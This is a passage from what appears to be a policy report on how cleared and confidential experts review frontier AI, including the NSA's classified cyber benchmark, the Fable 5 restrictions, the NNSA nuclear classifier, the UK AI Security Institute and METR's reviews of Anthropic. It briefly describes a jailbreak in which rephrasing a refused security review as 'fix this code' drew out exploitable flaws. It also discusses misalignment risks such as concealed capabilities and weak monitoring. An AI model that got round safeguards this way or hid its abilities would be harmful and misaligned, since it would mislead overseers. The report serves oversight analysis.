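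Joining can also change how experts treat everyone else. In his 2002 memoir, *Secrets*, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, recounts describing this effect to Henry Kissinger in late 1968, shortly before Kissinger became national security adviser. People who gain access to highly secret intelligence, Ellsberg told him, first feel foolish for having written about the subject without it. Soon they start to think everyone without it is a fool. When an outside expert advises them, they wonder what he would say if he knew what they know, and they stop learning from him.

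Ellsberg's warning is based only on his own experience in government, and he had good reason to dislike official secrecy by the time he published it. The 1996 cryptography committee provides some evidence against it. Its cleared members did not dismiss the uncleared public's ability to debate the policy, though having three uncleared colleagues may have helped. The warning is probably most relevant to full-time officials, because a professor who reads classified reports for six weeks and then returns to a university has to listen to uncleared people for the rest of the year.

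A cleared panel reviewing AI might dismiss a worrying result from an independent researcher because intelligence reports do not mention it, when the agencies have not noticed it yet. This would be a real danger because much of the best evidence on AI comes from people outside government.

### Ways to bring missing experts in

Temporary access is the quickest remedy for delay and could cut an eight-month wait to a few weeks for some applicants. However, foreign citizens cannot have it. Officials decide separately whether it covers compartmented intelligence, and nuclear weapons data normally require a final clearance. Officials can also withdraw temporary access without a right of appeal, so an adviser who relies on it has even less protection than one who holds a clearance, which an agency can also revoke.

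A cleared panel can also ask uncleared experts to explain the public science, then combine it with classified information in private. This works well if the question reveals nothing secret, as would often be true of questions about how a training method works. It is harder when the question itself is sensitive. If classified intelligence indicates that terrorists are stuck on a particular step in making a pathogen, the panel cannot simply ask a biologist whether a model's advice would solve that step. It could ask about 20 steps, including that one, without saying why. The biologist's answer would be less thorough, but still much more useful than no answer.

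This arrangement is weak because the outsiders never see the final argument, so they cannot tell whether the panel has misunderstood them. The panel also decides when to consult them, and if Ellsberg was right, it will do so less and less often.

JASON's experience with biology offers some hope for the longer term. After recruiting biologists and retraining physicists in the 1990s, the group went on to study how to counter microbes that an enemy might engineer to be deadlier. By 2011 Roy Schwitters, then its head, was speaking of "a crackerjack biology crowd". A clear advantage of retraining for a cleared panel is that the members being retrained already have clearances.

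But JASON took many years to build up that expertise, which would be too slow for frontier AI. A few training sessions can teach a physicist to ask good questions about a model, but they cannot replace the experience of training a very large one, which few people outside the companies have. Recruiting does not avoid the filters either, because new members also need clearances. The most useful recruits may be people who have recently left a frontier company, and many of them will still own its shares.

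## Government reviews of frontier AI behind classification

Nobody has announced a cleared panel of outside experts to review frontier AI in the United States. Government staff do the classified reviews, led by the NSA. Of the few outsiders publicly known to have taken part, most did so because a company invited them.

### The classified benchmark and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 assigns the review of frontier models to government officials. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop the classified cyber benchmark in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. The NSA director consults other officials before deciding which models it covers. Developers help design the voluntary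 framework for early access. The order's section on frontier models mentions researchers only as people agencies may share assessments with. An agency could still hire a cleared professor as a consultant, but the order doesn't require it.

A participating developer first asks whether its model is covered. If it is, the government reviews the model for up to 30 days, after which trusted partners chosen by the company and the government together get early access. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It warns that collecting such details in federal systems could attract attackers.

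The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could pass it and still help someone make a pathogen or behave unpredictably when it works on its own.

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Fortune (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent edits. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that they asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download.

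The three companies with the most at stake could therefore comment on the rules, but most independent scientists could not read them. Officials said they were also talking to many other companies, but Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect British testers.

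Keeping the test items secret makes sense because a published set of hacking tests would help attackers measure and improve their own systems, but that doesn't explain why the rest of the process is secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules for encryption used to state a key length publicly, so companies knew when the rules applied, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. An equivalent rule for AI would be harder to write because no single number describes how well a model can hack. Officials could still name the kinds of capability that trigger a review and say how many reviews they have done.

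The public now gets less information than it used to. De Mooy reports that, days after the president signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian AI testing office, to stop publishing its assessments of models. By August, about 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations.

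### The senators' question about independent experts

On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent six senior officials a letter with nine questions about how the administration restricts access to models (US Senate, 2026). The fourth question was whether independent, third-party experts could take part in the benchmarking, in what capacity and under what legal authority. The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

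No reply appears to be public. The administration may have answered privately, so this does not prove that it has no outside experts. But an official could confirm that such experts exist without revealing any test items.

By early September, others had sued federal agencies over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

The secret reviews may also be tougher than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), dated 6 December, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The article does not name the models or explain what "rejected" meant in practice, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the report. If the article is right, the order's statement that it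 creates no licensing system does not accurately describe what happens.

VandeHei also argues that only the NSA has the skills and staff to test the best models and handle a sudden crisis in encryption. This is a reasonable argument for putting the agency in charge of testing, but a weaker one for having no outside check. The NSA also breaks codes and gathers intelligence, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. Cleared outsiders might notice if the agency's interest in using such a model affected its judgement.

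### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the president signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used a much blunter power when it told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. This account comes from the senators' letter. The letter also says that the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

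The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The two sides had negotiated in private for 18 days. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration.

One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, read the report behind the order. She runs the security company Luta Security and had helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking tools. The fullest account of her part is in an unsigned blog post, Peak of Trending's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls*, so its details deserve some caution. Researchers at Amazon had given the models code with known security flaws and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused, but when they then asked it to "fix this code", it did. With some manual work, they turned its answers into test scripts, which could also help an attacker find the flaws.

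Moussouris concluded that this was not a jailbreak. Defenders have to find a flaw to repair it, so a model that cannot reveal flaws cannot help them. She thought the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse at defence. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, and Anthropic said that a competing OpenAI model could do the same things.

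Moussouris's reading helps outsiders more than the government's explanation did, because she described the technique and they could test her argument against their own experience. But Anthropic, which badly wanted the restrictions lifted, chose her and gave her the report. She also saw only what Anthropic had. Peak of Trending cites reporting by Semafor that the White House had wider worries about Chinese access to such models. If officials relied on intelligence about Chinese access, she could have been right about the jailbreak and still have missed their main reason for the restrictions.

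Amazon also had conflicts of interest as a reviewer, since it is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider and sells competing models. Its chief executive reportedly took the finding to the Treasury secretary before telling Anthropic. None of this makes the researchers' tests wrong, but a review process should record such ties before anyone acts on a result.

It is unclear whether Moussouris's opinion affected the outcome. The restrictions ended after she published it, but also after Anthropic's engineers had gone to Washington and the commerce secretary had spoken regularly with the company. The officials have not said what persuaded them.

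The same blog post says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours on the models before launch without finding a universal way around the safeguards. According to a source close to Anthropic, the government had also approved the release. If so, a classified review did not settle the question even within the government, because one company's finding overturned its result within three days of launch.

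### The nuclear partnership

The NNSA and Anthropic have shared a problem that neither could handle alone, because Anthropic has the model and its users' conversations, while the agency knows which facts would help someone build a bomb. Nuclear weapons data are also legally unusual, because the Atomic Energy Act treats them as secret no matter who produces them. A company that wrote its own detailed test could therefore create secrets that its staff are not allowed to hold.

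The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024, in a Top Secret computing environment. After about a year, it gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying questions from ordinary ones on topics such as nuclear power or medicine. Officials wrote the list at a level they could share with Anthropic's technical and policy staff, so the company learned what to look for without receiving the secret information behind the indicators.

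Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a second AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless. The company did not want to give users' private conversations to the government, so it tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts. In August 2025 it reported a headline accuracy of 96%, and said the classifier had caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms.

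Accuracy, the headline number, is the least useful of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts in the test. With no false alarms and 5.2% of dangerous prompts missed, accuracy rises whenever the testers add more harmless prompts, even if the classifier gets no better. If a test of 100 harmless prompts produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean 30,000 mistakes in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic found more false alarms in real use, when news from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and it added a step that looks at related conversations together.

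Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Wired that year that a model with no sensitive nuclear data in its training would do badly on the NNSA's questions anyway. A reassuring result might then show only that the model knew little, and would not show that the questions were thorough. She also objected to giving private companies a role in such sensitive work. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists took the risk more seriously, but wanted Anthropic to describe the danger it had in mind in more detail, and worried that classification would make this hard.

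Both criticisms are difficult to answer in public. An uncleared physicist can check the arithmetic but cannot read the indicators, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier's 94.8% detection rate measures the right things. A small cleared panel could check this well, though there is no public sign that anyone has asked one to. Three or four retired weapons designers with no ties to Anthropic could read the list, write their own prompts and publish only the share that the classifier caught.

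### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. Its staff go through security vetting, and many came from universities and AI companies. Like the American reviewers, they depend on developers to give them models voluntarily. The British and American reviewers differ mainly in how much they publish.

In May 2024 the institute published results for five leading models, which it did not name. All five were easy to jailbreak, it reported, and several could answer chemistry and biology questions at an expert level. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, published joint tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In December 2025 the institute summarised its tests of more than 30 models. It reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, although jailbreaks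 for the newest ones took its experts much longer to find.

The institute still withholds a good deal, including its most sensitive questions about weapons, and it has sometimes reported trends without identifying the models. Readers have to trust it on those points. But outside researchers can see what kind of task it set, compare its results with their own and argue about the interpretation, as they have done. British secrecy laws are not noticeably less strict than American ones, so the contrast suggests that an agency can vet its staff, handle dangerous material and still publish most of its conclusions.

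However, the institute's staff are civil servants, and a minister could tell them to stop publishing, much as the White House reportedly told CAISI. They bring scientific skill into government but lack the independence of a panel that can refuse a sponsor.

| Review | Who reviews | What they see | What the public gets | Outside scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Unreleased models and classified cyber tests | Neither the framework nor the results | None announced |
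| Fable 5 order | Commerce Department and White House | Amazon's report, perhaps intelligence | No official technical explanation | One, whom Anthropic chose |
| Nuclear partnership | NNSA and Anthropic | The agency sees the model; the company sees a list of indicators | Summary accuracy figures | None announced |
| UK AI Security Institute | Vetted government staff | Models before and after release | Many results, with sensitive details removed | Mostly as recruits |

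### The NSA and cryptography research, December 2026

In the latest case, officials want to control research as well as review its results. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

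The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to keep any further work within a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, noted that the request was weeks old by then and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it. Reuters then reported, from two anonymous sources, that Google had also paused such work. One source said that Anthropic had held back since October and that Google's work had almost stopped in November.

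A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also described rules that the NSA had shown to the companies. The rules might require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency the first look at any significant code-breaking result, and prevent customers from using commercial models to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

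In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the lattice results that Anthropic had just published and outside cryptographers had reviewed. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years early.

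The statement did not announce a pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that the companies said they were restricting access to cryptographic research, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they will not publish their methods. These restrictions are consistent with the reports of a pause but do not confirm them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that it was right for the government to decide who sees such work.

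Outsiders have had to interpret official warnings without seeing the mathematics. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries part of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026) reports that the NSA joined two other offices the same day in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them years later. But a bank deciding how fast to replace its systems needs to know how far off an attack is, and nobody it could hire is allowed to tell it.

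Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She said nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, was blunter, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The companies cited Goldwasser in their statement to explain why they test their models' skill at code-breaking.

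A pause could be justified even if rivals will eventually find the same weaknesses. If the government expects that to take them another year, hospitals and banks can use the year to change their encryption. The length of the lead is hard to estimate. One of the sources told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead. However, the general gap between models is a poor guide to when someone in another country will work on this particular problem.

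A clearance rule would also decide who may continue their own research, whereas in the earlier cases clearance decided which outsiders could see the government's secrets. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might be barred from work they had done themselves. Companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the key research for American staff, which would exclude some of the people best able to check it. The legal basis is also uncertain, because ordinary classification rules do not normally cover a company's own research, and cryptography has no equivalent of the special law on nuclear data.

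The NSA has tried voluntary review before. In 1980, after its director had warned that academic papers on cryptography could harm national security, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which included university mathematicians and computer scientists as well as the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors send papers to the agency before publishing them, with no penalty for refusing. A committee of five people with clearances, two of them chosen by the NSA director, would advise on disagreements. Only George Davida, a computer scientist on whom the government had once imposed a secrecy order, dissented. Some researchers did send in papers over the following years, and the agency seldom asked for changes. Researchers who disliked the arrangement could ignore it and publish, since work on cryptography then required few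 resources beyond a university post. The strongest AI models belong to a handful of companies, so a voluntary request to three of them can now stop a large part of the field.

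## Expert reviews of confidential AI material without government clearance

AI companies can show confidential material to outside experts without involving the government. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic did this with a group of cryptographers and with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The cryptographers reviewed mathematical results that Anthropic published two weeks later, so other specialists can check their judgement. METR reviewed internal data on how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, and the evidence it found most useful is still mostly confidential.

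### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, names 21 members. Seventeen list only universities or public research institutes as workplaces, including Stanford, MIT, EPFL in Switzerland and the National University of Singapore. The other four list a company: IBM, the cryptography firms QEDIT and Duality Technologies, and the venture capital firm a16z. None lists Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. At least five members work outside the United States. All 21 serve in a personal capacity, so their employers have not endorsed the group's work.

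The group names no funder and does not explain how it chooses members. Funding may not have mattered much for two weeks of reading mathematics, since academics often do such work unpaid. If the group takes on a permanent role, readers will want to know who pays for it, especially if AI companies do.

The public first heard of the group from Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Weis then clarified that it was "not an Anthropic group". On 16 November Anthropic had sent several of the group's members unpublished results on lattice cryptography. Nobody has said how the company chose these members, or whether anyone it approached refused.

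Lattice cryptography is a leading candidate to replace today's public-key encryption, which a large quantum computer could break. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. In a typical system, an attacker has to recover secret numbers from a set of equations with small random errors added. Designers can build the lattice from repeating blocks, which makes the system more efficient but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. The US standards ML-KEM (for agreeing on secret keys) and ML-DSA (for digital signatures) use these structured lattices. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but may be harder to attack.

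### What the cryptographers found

CIRG's members published no formal question from Anthropic, but they answered whether the results broke the two new standards and whether to change plans, which most users would want to know. Anthropic's main result was a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain problems on structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), dated 30 November, concluded that the attack currently needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits, would be far too few for the attack to break the weakest versions of the standards.

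The result still matters because of how the attack's running time grows. If n is the size of each block and the number of blocks stays the same, the running time grows roughly like n^(log n). With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring other factors that make the real attack much slower, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the running time from 256^8, or 2^64, to 512^9, or 2^81. If it grew like 2^n, it would go from 2^256 to 2^512. Making the blocks larger therefore adds much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and use more blocks to reach higher security levels, so the finding does not directly imply a weakness in either.

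The group expected the attack to improve soon, but did not know whether improvements would make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support, consider combining systems based on different mathematics, and make each system easy to replace. The group urged NIST and other standards bodies to approve a wider range of designs, including less efficient ones.

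### What they could not check

An expert can check a proof using only the proof itself, so CIRG did not have to trust Anthropic about the attack, but it had to rely much more on the company's word about what its search had failed to find. Anthropic said it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. The company had also proved results that strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG took all of this as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured systems are secure.

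But a failed search is reassuring only if it was thorough. Cryptographers learn much more when a model fails to break a system after a month of attacks than after an hour. The group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put into each. That request suggests the group did not have a full account from Anthropic.

CIRG also reviewed only what the company gave it. It mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices that build on an OpenAI result, but did not assess them. Its verdict does not cover the other weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in general terms on 5 December.

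The members may have been biased, because experts on lattices have often spent their careers building lattice systems. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design both of the standards under review. But a panel without such people would have understood the attack less well. Anthropic published the results at the same time, so sceptics can recalculate the resources the attack requires without having to trust the members.

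### A fortnight compared with JASON's summer

CIRG published its assessment 14 days after Anthropic shared the results. JASON usually takes about half a year, partly because it waits for its summer session. CIRG's cryptographers already knew the subject and didn't need clearances, which can take eight months to obtain.

They also had an easier task, because they were judging a few closely related mathematical results and used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. A JASON study may require members to learn about a weapons programme from briefings before they can judge it. JASON members meet for six weeks, while several of the cryptographers had only two weeks in the middle of a university term. CIRG was sensible to call its assessment "initial", since the reviewers of the Skipjack cipher had five weeks and still thought a full evaluation would take years.

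Even two weeks was long enough for rumours to spread. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, writes that *Nature* published a story about a possible breakthrough on 26 November, four days before the release. The new group's website then listed well-known cryptographers and promised a statement, which people took as a sign that something terrible had happened. Knodel praises the group's work but sees some irony in this reaction. A group that already existed and published routine assessments would probably have caused less alarm.

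### METR's October review of misalignment risk

METR has had harder questions to answer, since no proof can establish that a company's models are safe. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. That section relies on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

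Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on the company's private version of that report, and described their review as fairly lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They considered the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

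Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions. Readers still could not see all the evidence, because the private report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples made the reviewers think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, but readers cannot judge how serious the examples are.

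The terms have since changed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can no longer veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions. The October reviewers had started under the earlier terms and did not have this access.

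### Eleven weeks on research speed

METR's larger project examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If so, each generation of models could help build the next one sooner, leaving less time to test each one.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 person-days, slightly more than Britain's Technology Advisory Panel spent on all its work in 2019. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

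METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement uses an index that combines many test scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

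When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do, so that their scores better reflect real progress.

METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

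AP (2026) summarised the result by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is fair, but it omits that the result applies only to well-specified tasks. Ordinary research also involves choosing problems and judging ambiguous results, and the tests provide much less evidence about whether AI has sped those up.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their top-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic told them it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

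METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings relied on the removed material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that readers lost, among other things, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss because the forecast depends on that analysis. Even if research is now twice as fast, the acceleration may fade if researchers soon run short of computing power or good training tasks. METR says it found no sign of such a limit, but outsiders cannot examine how it searched for one.

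Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published figures. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about how to put it together. Another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same material. A reader who trusts METR's judgement should take its estimate of about a twofold acceleration seriously, but the published analysis alone supports only a range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

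The redactions also leave much less public than a METR staff member had recently argued for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) said that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own views. Cotra argued that publishing the evidence would let other companies copy methods that work, bring in scientists who have less to gain from rapid progress, and help the public tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepted that some redactions were unavoidable.

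### What access revealed

Outsiders can still see how METR's access was useful. On the same day, METR published a review of the part of the August risk report that covers automated research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below twofold. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly be more than twofold.

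METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference is tiny, but it matters when a safety policy has a threshold near two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

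Nobody without access to the private report could have noticed the omission. METR could point it out because it had seen both versions and was free to publish its opinion. Selective quotation by a government sponsor is just as hard to detect from outside.

### The company as sponsor

Anthropic has much the same power over these reviews as a government sponsor has over a cleared panel. It chooses the reviewers, agrees to the scope, decides what they may see, can remove evidence before publication and can end the arrangement. Its power is greater in one respect, because nobody can file a freedom-of-information request with Anthropic. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full assessment, but Congress could decline to do so.

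The redactions are plausibly justified, because details of how Anthropic trains its models would help competitors, and publishing them might speed up the race that worries METR. But the company could use the same rule to withhold an embarrassing fact, such as a safety test it skipped to save time. Government secrecy creates the same difficulty, because officials can say that disclosure would help an adversary when their real aim is to avoid embarrassment.

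Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the independence rules for accountants.

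Money seems a smaller problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it got free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Losing Anthropic's goodwill would therefore not threaten its finances, much as losing JASON's daily fee would not threaten a tenured professor's. But METR could not replace the access Anthropic gives it, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

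METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It expected Anthropic to correct the report, but published its original review alongside an updated one and told readers to use the original. A JASON member with the same complaint about a classified programme could not have published it.

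The May review's criticism of the risk reports is better evidence of independence than the finding that research is accelerating. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. The finding was alarming, but it supported his warning. The criticism was more awkward for Anthropic, which allowed it as well.

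The two kinds of review differ most in what reviewers can say about the secrecy itself. When the NNSA blacked out JASON's plutonium summary, JASON's members could not tell the public whether the missing text mattered. METR could say that the missing evidence was central to its conclusions. Such a statement warns readers that the published figures are not the whole case. A government sponsor could grant its reviewers the same right without releasing any secrets.

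METR has not always judged whether the cuts were reasonable. In March, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on sabotage by AI models and largely accepted the company's reasons. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the private evidence. Readers need to know which of these happened, because a reviewer who saw the missing text and agrees with the cut is much more reassuring than one who reports only having seen some of the text.

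### What a company cannot share

A private agreement gives reviewers access only to what the company has. METR can ask Anthropic how it protects its model weights, but the company may not know which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal them or what methods they use. METR would need that information to judge whether the protection is good enough. Anthropic also cannot show METR the government's classified tests or secret knowledge of how weapons work.

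The cryptographers had the same limitation. They compared Anthropic's attack with the best attacks they knew of, but an intelligence agency may have a better one that it has never published. Their advice to continue replacing older encryption is sound on the public evidence. A reviewer with access to any secret evidence might want organisations to move faster, or to avoid one of the new standards.

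No company can supply its competitors' records. If METR had the same kind of internal data from OpenAI and Google as it had from Anthropic, it could probably say more about why the acceleration was 1.9 on Anthropic's models alone but 1.4 across all developers. It would need a separate agreement with each company, and each might redact different things, so even if all three cooperated, readers might not be able to compare the three reports.

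Government rules could also restrict who may do this work. The NSA has reportedly considered requiring clearance for sensitive cryptography research. If that requirement takes effect, a company might no longer be able to send its next result to a group like CIRG, whose members include people working in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France.

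## Proposals for cleared AI review and the arguments over them

Most published proposals for reviewing frontier AI rely on government staff, government-funded research centres or private auditors. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a standing panel of cleared outside scientists like JASON, although several people want experts to have access similar to JASON's. Five designs cover most of the range of proposals.

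### A JASON for frontier AI

A panel modeled on JASON would have about 40 cleared academics, who would choose their own successors and take questions from several agencies. Tenured members could more easily tell the NSA that its classified test of an AI model's hacking skills was bad than the agency's own employees could. A standing panel would also remember which of its earlier forecasts had failed.

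The idea may lack advocates because many people who write about frontier AI policy want someone to have the power to stop a dangerous release, and JASON can only advise. Many of the experts they would want on such a panel could not get security clearances.

### Testing by government research centres

The most detailed proposal for bringing outsiders into the classified review is Mingyan (Iris) Liu's, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). The four candidates are MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, both of which have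 managed JASON.

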